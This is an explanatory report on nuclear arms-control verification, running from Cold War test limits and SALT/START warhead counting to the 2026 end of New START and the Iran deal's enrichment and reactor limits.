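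In June 1988 William Burns, then director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling Soviet violations likely. This was a poor argument, since being unable to verify compliance is not evidence of a violation. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush's administration dropped the word "likely" and reported only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

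### Measuring with a cable beside the bomb

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismology with measurements at the test site, using a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments at the surface record how quickly it shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

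The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites, so a reading for a 150-kiloton test could fall between about 115 and 195 kilotons. That figure applied only to tests above 50 kilotons in types of rock the Americans already knew, a condition that officials often left out in public.

CORRTEX infers the energy of an explosion from the movement of the ground, as seismology does, although officials also called it a direct measurement. At a depth of about 700 metres, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Analysts must also choose which few milliseconds of data to use. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, 4.5 milliseconds of data gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons, while 3.7 milliseconds gave 60. Analysts could tell which to use only from experience with similar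 tests in similar rock.

In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismology. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but gave no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it.

CORRTEX also could not detect secret tests, because someone had to install the cable beforehand. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a complete test ban, wrote in 1988 that some people in government saw this as an advantage, because the longer negotiators spent on a method that could not verify a complete ban, the easier it would be to resist one. Van der Vink and Paine believe this was the administration's strategy, and Gaffney's account strongly supports their view because he was on the other side of the debate.

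The Soviets at first refused to allow the cables, but in 1988 they agreed to a joint experiment in which each country measured a test at the other's site. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. American officials insisted that the true yield was below 150. TASS, the Soviet state news agency, reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, which was also the planned yield.

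TASS exploited this, but the result was not a failure for CORRTEX. If the yield was 140 kilotons, the highest reading was 16 per cent too high, well within the accuracy that the Americans had promised. But the United States now had to explain why a test that measured above the limit was legal, as the Soviets had been doing for a decade.

### Ratification, seven weeks after the last Soviet test

Carter had withdrawn both treaties from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban and feared that opponents would use the ratification debate to block it. Reagan and Bush opposed a complete ban and said the United States had to ratify the two treaties, with better verification, before considering further limits. The United States and the Soviet Union said throughout that they were observing the 150-kiloton limit. Since neither had renounced the treaties, international law already obliged both countries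 not to defeat the treaties' purpose.

The Senate approved both treaties unanimously in September 1990, and ratification followed on 11 December. New rules set two verification thresholds below the 150-kiloton cap. Each country had to accept on-site inspections of any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and CORRTEX-type and seismic measurements of any test above 50.

By the time the elaborate rules for measuring Soviet explosions took effect, the Soviet Union had already carried out its last declared test, on 24 October 1990. Opposition to testing had grown after two tests in Kazakhstan released radioactive material in February 1989, and it soon spread to the plans for testing in the Arctic. The United States continued testing until 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium.

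### What the limit changed

The limit did little to reduce the number of tests. Between 1976 and ratification, the United States conducted about 220 and the Soviet Union about 278, or some 36 a year combined. The limit probably ended very large tests, since both countries had been testing well above 150 kilotons shortly before it took effect.

The limit did not stop either side from building more powerful weapons. The treaty capped tests, and separate agreements dealt with missiles and warheads. Designers became better at predicting a weapon's full yield from a smaller test. Missiles also became more accurate, so yield mattered less. The distance at which a blast will destroy a hardened target, such as a missile silo, grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. Halving a missile's miss distance therefore has about the same effect as an eightfold increase in yield. The treaty did not limit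 this substitute for yield, although both militaries would surely have pursued accuracy anyway.

The Heritage Foundation argued that the limit harmed American weapons. It said the MX and Trident II missiles had to use older warhead designs because engineers could no longer test new ones at full yield. It also said that the United States could not fix a fault in an existing weapon if the repair required a test above 150 kilotons, and that greater accuracy could not always make up for a lower yield against hardened Soviet targets. It quoted two senior Livermore officials who denied that weapon design had reached a natural plateau and blamed the treaty for the lack of progress.

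Weapons laboratories had an obvious interest in more testing, but these complaints are some of the best evidence that the limit constrained anyone. Batzel's testimony suggests that the constraint was modest, since the large tests before 1976 had already covered the most important new weapons.

Supporters also credit the treaty with preparing the way for a complete ban. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that the treaty led the two countries to share data on their testing programmes for the first time. Van der Vink and Paine agree that it set a useful precedent for intrusive inspections but think the long dispute over large tests delayed a complete ban.

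The technical contribution was smaller than the political one. Under a complete ban, inspectors need to detect small, secret explosions, and a cable beside a large, announced one doesn't help them do that. Seismic stations inside the Soviet Union were much more useful, but the first came from a private agreement in 1986 between the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary stations around the Kazakh test site. The next year the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 government-run stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there.

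### Nuclear testing in 2025 and 2026

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, in September 1996. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) that 179 countries had ratified it. The treaty still has no legal force because all 44 countries on a list it contains must ratify it first, and nine have not, including the United States, Russia and China. Even so, testing has almost stopped. The last recorded test was North Korea's in 2017, according to the United Nations.

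In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright later said the tests would not involve nuclear detonations, Fine Day Radio reported. Russia also threatened to resume testing, and both Russia and China denied Trump's claim that they were already testing, according to Lederer (2026) in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

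The Trump administration made a more specific accusation on 6 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. In the speech, circulated as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, he also accused China of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He alleged that China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. This can make the signal up to 70 times smaller at low frequencies. DiNanno also repeated an American claim that Russia had conducted very small nuclear tests in breach of its own moratorium.

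The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide monitoring network, replied the same day. Robert Floyd (2026) wrote in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. He added that the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more.

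On 17 February Floyd (2026) gave a more cautious answer than his first. He said the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and he said it was impossible to determine their cause with confidence from that data alone. His answer neither confirmed nor ruled out a small test. The CTBT provides ways to investigate such disputes, but they are unavailable until the treaty enters into force.

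China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published a rebuttal based on Floyd's first statement. Later in February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, supplied the seismic evidence. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nur test site, which he called a "probable explosion" that did not look like mining, the Star Tribune reported. A chemical explosion would also fit that description. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), published by the Polish research institute PISM, reported that no other government had confirmed the American claim as of mid-February. A Center for Strategic and International Studies study of satellite images was inconclusive, according to *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* in IBTimes UK.

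American officials now estimate the yield of the alleged Chinese test at 10 tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). That is 1/15,000 of the 150-kiloton limit that the 1974 treaty set for the United States and the Soviet Union. China was never a party to that treaty, but it has signed the CTBT, which bans all nuclear explosions.

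In August Yeaw argued that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume explosive testing, as Salem (2026) reported in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests, according to Trevithick (2026) in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. The CTBTO (2026) has called for more work to build confidence about tests below 500 tons.

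In May, France, Britain and the United States had proposed talks with Russia and China on better ways to detect tests of any size. CNN reported in October that Washington and Beijing had discussed visits to each other's test sites, and that China had suggested visits to weapons laboratories. Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had made no such proposal. In announcing a public event held on 8 October, the US mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". When Trump met the Chinese and Russian leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

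## Limits on missiles and warheads from SALT I to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited the deployment of nuclear weapons in the *Interim Agreement* (1972), part of a package known as SALT I, two years before the 150-kiloton treaty restricted their testing. The agreement froze the number of launchers, meaning the underground silos and submarine tubes that hold long-range missiles. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both countries later added thousands of warheads.

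### What the 1972 agreement froze

Under SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, though they could finish those already under construction. That limited the United States to 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union to 1,618, which was 91 more than it had at the time, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950, but they had to retire older launchers to go above 656 and 740 respectively. The agreement was to last five years.

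Negotiators chose to limit launchers because satellites could count them. A silo takes a long time to dig and cannot move, and a missile submarine spends months in a shipyard before it goes to sea. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", meaning satellites and other intelligence equipment, and not to deliberately hide launchers from them. The Americans wanted to ban mobile land-based launchers, which are harder to count, but dropped the demand to get a deal.

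Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. In 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning missiles with multiple warheads. The American proposal required on-site inspections, which the Soviets rejected. The Soviet proposal would have allowed flight tests to continue, letting the Soviets catch up with American technology.

### Several warheads on one missile

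A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries its warheads on a small manoeuvring stage. After the main engines burn out, this stage lines up with one target, releases a warhead, changes course slightly and releases the next. Some earlier missiles also carried several warheads but scattered them around a single target, so analysts usually count each missile's warheads as one.

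The American Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970, had three independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). The submarine-launched Poseidon followed in 1971 and could carry ten. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs in 1974.

Splitting up a missile's payload can increase the damage it does, even if the total yield falls. The Soviet SS-19 could carry either one warhead of 5.3 megatons (5,300 kilotons) or six of 0.4 megatons, according to Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, a study based on Soviet archives. The six smaller warheads have less than half the total yield, but a very large explosion wastes much of its energy on things it has already destroyed. The CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976) describes a crude adjustment for this, called equivalent megatonnage. It raises yields above one megaton to the power of 1/2 and smaller yields to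 the power of 2/3:

one large warhead: 5.3^(1/2) ≈ 2.3

six small warheads: 6 × 0.4^(2/3) ≈ 3.3

By this measure the six small warheads are about 40 per cent more destructive against cities and other large, unprotected targets. They can also hit six places instead of one.

The effect on the two arsenals is clear from the yearly estimates that Norris and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, compiled for the Natural Resources Defense Council:

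| Missiles at the end of the year | Launchers | Warheads | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, land and submarine, 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1.0 |
| US, land and submarine, 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2.4 |
| US, land and submarine, 1979 | 1,710 | 7,232 | 4.2 |
| Soviet, land only, 1972 | 1,547 | 1,547 | 1.0 |
| Soviet, land only, 1979 | 1,398 | 4,186 | 3.0 |
| Soviet, land only, 1984 | 1,398 | 6,420 | 4.6 |

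In 1969 the United States had ten more launchers than warheads because ten of its missiles carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, for sending launch orders. Over the next ten years it added more than 5,500 missile warheads without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union cut its land-based launchers by about a tenth between 1972 and 1979, while the number of warheads on them grew by a factor of 2.7.

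Norris and Cochran estimate that the American total, including bomber weapons, rose from 7,873 warheads in 1972 to 10,800 in 1979, and the Soviet total from 2,573 to 6,571. The Pentagon published lower figures that also rose steeply, from 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1972 to 9,200 and 5,000 at the start of 1979. The Pentagon counted fewer bomber weapons, among other differences, and Norris and Cochran assumed that every Soviet missile carried a full load of warheads, which they thought unlikely.

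### Whether the freeze caused the growth

The number of warheads began growing before the agreement. American missile warheads more than doubled between the end of 1969 and the end of 1972. The Soviet Union started developing its first MIRVed missiles in 1969 and 1970, during a bitter internal dispute known as the "small civil war". According to Podvig, the dispute was over whether to keep relying on vulnerable missiles, which were useful mainly for striking first, or to build missiles that could survive an attack. Soviet leaders chose missiles with multiple warheads, based in hardened silos.

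The freeze didn't hold down the number of American launchers either, because that number had not changed since 1967. It probably constrained the Soviet Union more, although Soviet silo building was already slowing, from about 300 new launchers in 1970 to 36 in 1972. Its clearest effect was that the Soviets gave up about 200 of their oldest land-based launchers in exchange for putting more missiles on submarines.

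The freeze arguably made the growth in warheads worse by encouraging both countries to put more money into MIRVs, though it did not start the build-up. Once neither country could add silos, the obvious way to enlarge a missile force was to put more warheads on each missile, and bigger missiles became more valuable. The CIA noted in 1976 that MIRVs and the prospect of long-term limits on delivery vehicles had made a missile's payload more important. American officials had hoped the freeze would slow Soviet missile development, but Time magazine judged that hope mistaken.

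### Attempts to limit the size of missiles

The negotiators had foreseen that a country might replace small missiles with larger ones, so they agreed not to convert silos for light or older missiles into silos for modern heavy ones. They also agreed not to increase the dimensions of silos "significantly", which they defined as more than 10 to 15 per cent. This still allowed much larger silos, because one that is 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper has about 1.5 times the volume (1.15³). SALT II, the next treaty, limited the increase in volume to 32 per cent.

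The two sides never agreed on what counted as a heavy missile. On the day of the signing, the American delegation expressed regret that the Soviets would not accept a common definition. It announced, in a statement that did not bind the Soviets, that it would treat any missile as heavy if it was significantly larger in volume than the largest existing light missile.

The Soviet Union then began replacing the SS-11, a light missile, with the SS-19, which could lift several times as much. Engineers also fitted larger missiles into existing silos. Gas pressure pushed some new Soviet missiles out before their engines ignited, so the silo needed less room for exhaust. American critics accused Moscow of cheating, but Moscow had never accepted the definition of a heavy missile that they said it had violated.

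Many of these critics wanted to limit throw-weight, the total weight of the warheads, decoys and manoeuvring stage that a missile can carry. A limit on throw-weight is harder to evade than a limit on launchers because it restricts how many warheads a country could eventually fit on its missiles. The Soviet Union had led in missile throw-weight by a wide margin since the late 1960s, but the CIA found a rough balance once it added the payload of bombers. The United States also had more warheads, and its missiles were better able to destroy hardened targets. The agency concluded that it was becoming harder to tell which country had the advantage.

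By the late 1970s many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability", a period of several years in which the Soviets could destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles by firing as few as 210 of their 1,400. If each of the 210 carried ten warheads, the Soviets would have two warheads for almost every American silo.

Podvig shows that this fear was exaggerated. American intelligence thought that half the warheads from the improved Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. In Soviet flight tests the distance was about 400 metres, too far for reliable attacks on hardened silos. He estimates that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had described in the early 1980s. Throw-weight was therefore a poor guide to the danger unless analysts also knew the missiles' accuracy. Even so, the fear helped persuade the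 United States to build the MX and Trident II missiles.

### SALT II and counting by type

President Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each country to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, due to fall to 2,250. Within that total, each could have up to 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles, of which up to 820 could be on land. The treaty also finally defined a heavy missile, as one larger than the largest light missile then in service. This made the disputed SS-19 the upper limit for light missiles.

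Satellites still could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators counted missiles by type. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. The treaty also barred each country from putting more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested. Flight tests were a good basis for these rules because each side could watch the other's tests with radar and pick up the missiles' radio signals.

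Test records could still be misleading. The United States designed its submarine-launched Trident I missile to carry eight warheads and intended to deploy it with eight. But American officials listed it with seven because, Norris and Cochran explain, that was the most it had released in a test by May 1979.

The Senate never approved SALT II, partly because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments largely observed its limits for several years. In September 1985 the United States retired a missile submarine, the Sam Rayburn, to stay under the ceiling on MIRVed missiles. Retiring the submarine is better evidence of restraint than anything the United States did under SALT I. President Ronald Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986.

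The ceilings were high enough for both arsenals to keep growing. In some projections, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to deploy as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, but the Soviet Union deployed about 6,400. SALT II may explain some of the difference, but American intelligence had also overestimated Soviet missiles in other ways.

### START I and a ceiling on warheads

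START I, signed in 1991, limited the two countries to 6,000 warheads each, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. It also capped the missiles and bombers that carried the warheads, and it limited the total throw-weight of each country's missiles to 3,600 tonnes, a little over half the Soviet level at the time. SALT I had not limited warheads or throw-weight.

The 6,000-warhead limit relied partly on counting rules. Negotiators assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors checked that no missile carried more. The rules greatly undercounted bomber weapons. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could hold. Each country also had to share the radio data from its missile tests, which helped the other work out how many warheads a missile could release.

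By January 2005 Russia had 981 deployed missiles and bombers with 4,732 warheads attributed to them, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2005). The United States had 1,225 missiles and bombers. Both totals were well below START I's limit of 1,600, but the treaty was not the only reason. The Cold War had ended, and Russia could not afford to replace many of its ageing missiles.

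START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles altogether. It never took effect.

### New START and the actual number of warheads

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the launcher limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly fill. The treaty did not limit throw-weight.

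For missiles, the two countries now counted the warheads actually on board, so they could comply by removing warheads without scrapping the missiles. The United States, for example, cut every Minuteman III to one warhead. Inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count the objects on its front end, though the host country could cover those objects to hide their design. Each heavy bomber still counted as one warhead, although the Federation of American Scientists estimates that up to 800 nuclear weapons are available for American bombers.

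The two countries exchanged figures every six months. In September 2015 the United States reported 1,538 warheads on 762 deployed missiles and bombers, according to *United States nuclear forces, 2016* (2016). That was 105 fewer warheads than a year earlier, mainly because of routine fluctuations in the force. Outsiders could learn a lot from these totals. For example, once every American land-based missile carried one warhead and every bomber counted as one, anyone could subtract the number of those missiles and bombers from the warhead total to find how many warheads were on submarines.

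The United States and Russia both met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline. Inspectors carried out more than 300 visits before the pandemic halted them in March 2020, and the visits never resumed.

### Russia's suspension and the end of the limits

President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) attributes the suspension to problems with the treaty's implementation and to American actions that it describes as contrary to the treaty's principles. Putin demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine before Russia would return. Russia stopped sharing data, notifications and signals from missile tests, and the United States responded in kind.

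American officials then had to rely on their own intelligence. They reported that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. But in their 2024 report they said that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number. Satellites and other intelligence could therefore rule out a large breach but not a small one. Inspectors might have been able to settle whether there had been a small breach by looking at the missiles.

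In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments reached no agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving US and Russian long-range nuclear forces without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972.

Hours later Trump called for a new treaty instead of an extension of the old limits (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). The next day DiNanno called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", in the speech in which he accused China of nuclear testing (RFE/RL, 2026). On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would hold its forces steady for now if the United States did the same (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear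 Disarmament Monitor*). A State Department official later denied that there was any informal agreement to keep the limits.

The United States and Russia could add warheads to existing missiles much faster than they could build new missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically put 400 to 500 more warheads on its submarines over many months. The country could also double the 400 on its land-based missiles, though this would take much longer. Loading bombers would take only days or weeks. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines, and hundreds of weapons to its bombers. If both countries added as many as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, but the Federation considers this highly unlikely.

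Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told the Senate in February that Russia could quickly pull ahead in an arms race, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. She argued that observing the old limits informally would still be useful. Congress had already provided $62 million in 2025 to start reopening submarine missile tubes that the navy had disabled to comply with the treaty.

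Six months after New START expired, Kommersant reported that Russia and the United States were holding no talks on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. The Trump administration wanted a better agreement that included China. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

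On the morning of the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China halted its own build-up, and that this would be hard for him. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi Jinping did not repeat that condition in his published remarks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

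## Limits on Iran's uranium enrichment and the Arak reactor

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed in return to lift economic sanctions. The SALT and START treaties had limited existing weapons, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the plan limited the equipment and material it could have used to make one. That makes the plan the closest nuclear counterpart to proposals for limiting AI chips.

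Iran has long insisted that its nuclear programme is peaceful. American intelligence agencies concluded that it had run a weapons programme and halted it in late 2003.

### Working backwards from a year

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share by passing uranium gas through many linked centrifuges. Fuel for power reactors usually contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, some research reactors use 20 per cent, and nuclear weapons use about 90 per cent.

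Enrichment percentages are a poor guide to the work required. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work of reaching 90 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020).

Negotiators used breakout time as a common measure for trading many possible limits against each other. Before an interim deal in 2013 froze parts of the programme, Iran's breakout time was about two to three months. The United States wanted at least a year. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the US National Security Council, later explained that this would leave time to organise an international response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The target therefore came from a judgement about diplomacy, since nothing physical changes at twelve months. A State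 Department official told the research service that breakout time was "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically".

Officials then looked for a combination of limits that would keep Iran a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest model, the IR-1, and only to 3.67 per cent. It could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium enriched to that level in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, or the equivalent in other forms. Before the agreement, Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges installed, of which about 9,900 were enriching uranium, according to the Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal*. It also had about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium.

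Iran agreed to these limits in *Annex I*, the nuclear section of the agreement, as published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). The annex does not mention breakout time, and the one-year figure was an American estimate. If Iran became better at enrichment, it could comply in full and still have a breakout time of less than a year.

### Why one limit would not have been enough

Breakout time depends on how fast a country can enrich uranium, how much enriched uranium it starts with, and how highly enriched that uranium already is. A country that accepts a limit on one of these can compensate with the others. The Arms Control Association gives figures for three periods:

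| Period | Centrifuges in use | Enriched uranium | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 interim deal | More than 10,000 IR-1s | Enough low-enriched uranium for about six bombs after further enrichment, plus about 200 kg at 20 per cent | 2 to 3 months |
| Under the 2015 agreement | 5,060 IR-1s | 300 kg at 3.67 per cent | About 12 months |
| June 2020, after Iran began breaking the limits | More than 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred advanced machines | 1,088 kg at 2 to 4.5 per cent | 3 to 6 months |

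In June 2020 Iran was using only about a fifth more IR-1 centrifuges than the agreement allowed, yet its breakout time had fallen by at least half. Its advanced centrifuges explain some of the drop, and its larger uranium stockpile probably explains much of the rest.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's critical analysis, *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, calculated that if the stockpile stayed at 300 kg, Iran would have needed 65,000 IR-1 centrifuges, about 13 times the permitted number, to break out in four weeks. But a stockpile limit alone would have let Iran build those centrifuges, and a limit on the enrichment level alone would have let it accumulate unlimited 3.67 per cent uranium.

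Counting centrifuges has the same weakness as counting launchers under SALT I, because some centrifuges, like some launchers, can do much more than others. The annex therefore specified the model and restricted research on better ones. Iran could test its advanced IR-6 centrifuge, but had to wait until eight and a half years into the agreement to start testing up to 30 together. The annex also barred Iran from working on other enrichment methods, such as lasers, for ten years.

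Critics complained that the agreement left too much equipment in Iran. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, called it "laughable" to assume that Iran would break out using only 5,060 centrifuges when it had roughly 14,000 more in storage. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, by a contributor to the American factsheet on the 2013 deal, agreed that Iran would use the stored machines but argued that installing them would take time. Iran had added about 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 the next year, and inspectors would quickly have noticed an attempt to add 13,000.

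The Brookings article also argued against destroying the spare centrifuges. Without spares, Iran would have demanded a factory to replace machines that broke, and legal production there could have hidden illegal production. This was a good reason to store the spares instead, even though that limit looked less impressive, provided that inspectors could keep monitoring the storage hall.

### The Arak reactor

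Bombs can also be made from plutonium, which reactors produce as they run. Iran was building a reactor at Arak that could have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year, according to Brookings. The agreement required Iran to redesign the reactor to produce no more than 20 MWt, half the planned output. The American limit on power reactors was 190 times higher, but it addressed the risk of accidents.

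Halving the Arak reactor's power would, by itself, have cut its plutonium output only by about half. The redesign also replaced natural uranium fuel with low-enriched uranium, and together the changes cut expected production to less than a kilogram a year. At that rate, Iran would have needed several years to produce enough plutonium for one weapon. Iran also agreed to send all the reactor's used fuel abroad for as long as the reactor ran and, for 15 years, not to extract plutonium from any used fuel.

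Iran had to remove the original reactor vessel and fill its openings with concrete, which is harder to undo than putting centrifuges in storage. The new reactor never ran. It was still under construction and contained no nuclear material when an attack damaged it in June 2025.

### Watching the supply chain

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked compliance. The Belfer Center describes three layers of inspection: Iran's ordinary agreement with the IAEA, an Additional Protocol giving inspectors wider access, and measures unique to the 2015 deal. Inspectors could visit the Natanz enrichment plant every day. Instruments measured enrichment continuously, and electronic seals reported whether anyone had disturbed them.

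Monitoring also covered the stages before enrichment. The IAEA was to track all of Iran's uranium ore concentrate to the conversion plant for 25 years. For 20 years, it was to count the main rotating parts of centrifuges and monitor the machines that made them.

This was important because the US government had long thought Iran more likely to make bomb material in a secret plant than in an inspected one. The one-year breakout estimate did not cover a secret plant. But Iran would have needed uranium and centrifuges to run one, so monitoring the supply of both made the limits on declared plants harder to evade. Applying the Additional Protocol and monitoring the agreement cost relatively little, at €10.4 million a year according to the IAEA (2025).

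Access to suspicious sites that Iran had not declared was more contentious. If the IAEA asked to visit one, it and Iran had 14 days to reach an agreement. If they failed, a commission of the parties had up to seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran then had three days to carry it out, for a total of up to 24 days. The commission could decide with five of its eight votes. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union held five, so Iran could not block a request even with Russian and Chinese support. Critics feared that Iran would use the delay to clean up a small site, while supporters replied that traces of uranium are difficult to remove.

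### Limits with expiry dates

Each limit had its own duration, counted from 16 January 2016, when the agreement took effect:

| Commitment | Duration | Scheduled end |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Stockpile of no more than 300 kg | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No enrichment at the underground Fordow plant | 15 years | January 2031 |
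| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

The Congressional Research Service expected breakout time to start falling once the first limits expired. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* gave a slightly more optimistic assessment, because further restrictions on advanced centrifuges would hold Iran's total enrichment capacity steady until year 13.

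Opponents saw the expiry dates as the agreement's worst flaw, since Iran could wait and then legally build a much larger programme. Defenders pointed out that monitoring would outlast the caps, so others would notice any rapid expansion. But inspectors would have had no grounds to stop a legal expansion, so the defenders' case depended mainly on what governments might achieve before the caps expired. The Hoover Institution's *The JCPOA was flawed, but it bought time* (2026) takes roughly this position.

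The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Are we witnessing a JCPOA redux?* criticises the agreement for largely ignoring Iran's missiles, drones and allied armed groups, which Israel considers as important as the nuclear programme. Defense Priorities' *Why Iran talks should deal only with nuclear issues* (2026) argues for limiting negotiations to the nuclear programme, and that Iran's recent weakness is a chance to win much stricter nuclear limits.

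### Compliance, withdrawal and breaches

Iran had to give up a large part of its programme to comply. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the IAEA certified before sanctions relief began that Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and eliminated 98 per cent of its enriched uranium. This is much clearer evidence that a cap changed behaviour than the American reactor limit provides.

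The IAEA's regular reports then showed Iran keeping to the enrichment limits. Its stock of heavy water, a liquid used in reactors like Arak, twice rose slightly above 130 tonnes in 2016. The annex described that figure as an estimate of Iran's needs, so it was debatable whether it was a cap.

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire, inspections were too weak, and the agreement did not restrain Iran's missiles or support for armed groups. The IAEA had not reported any breach of the enrichment limits.

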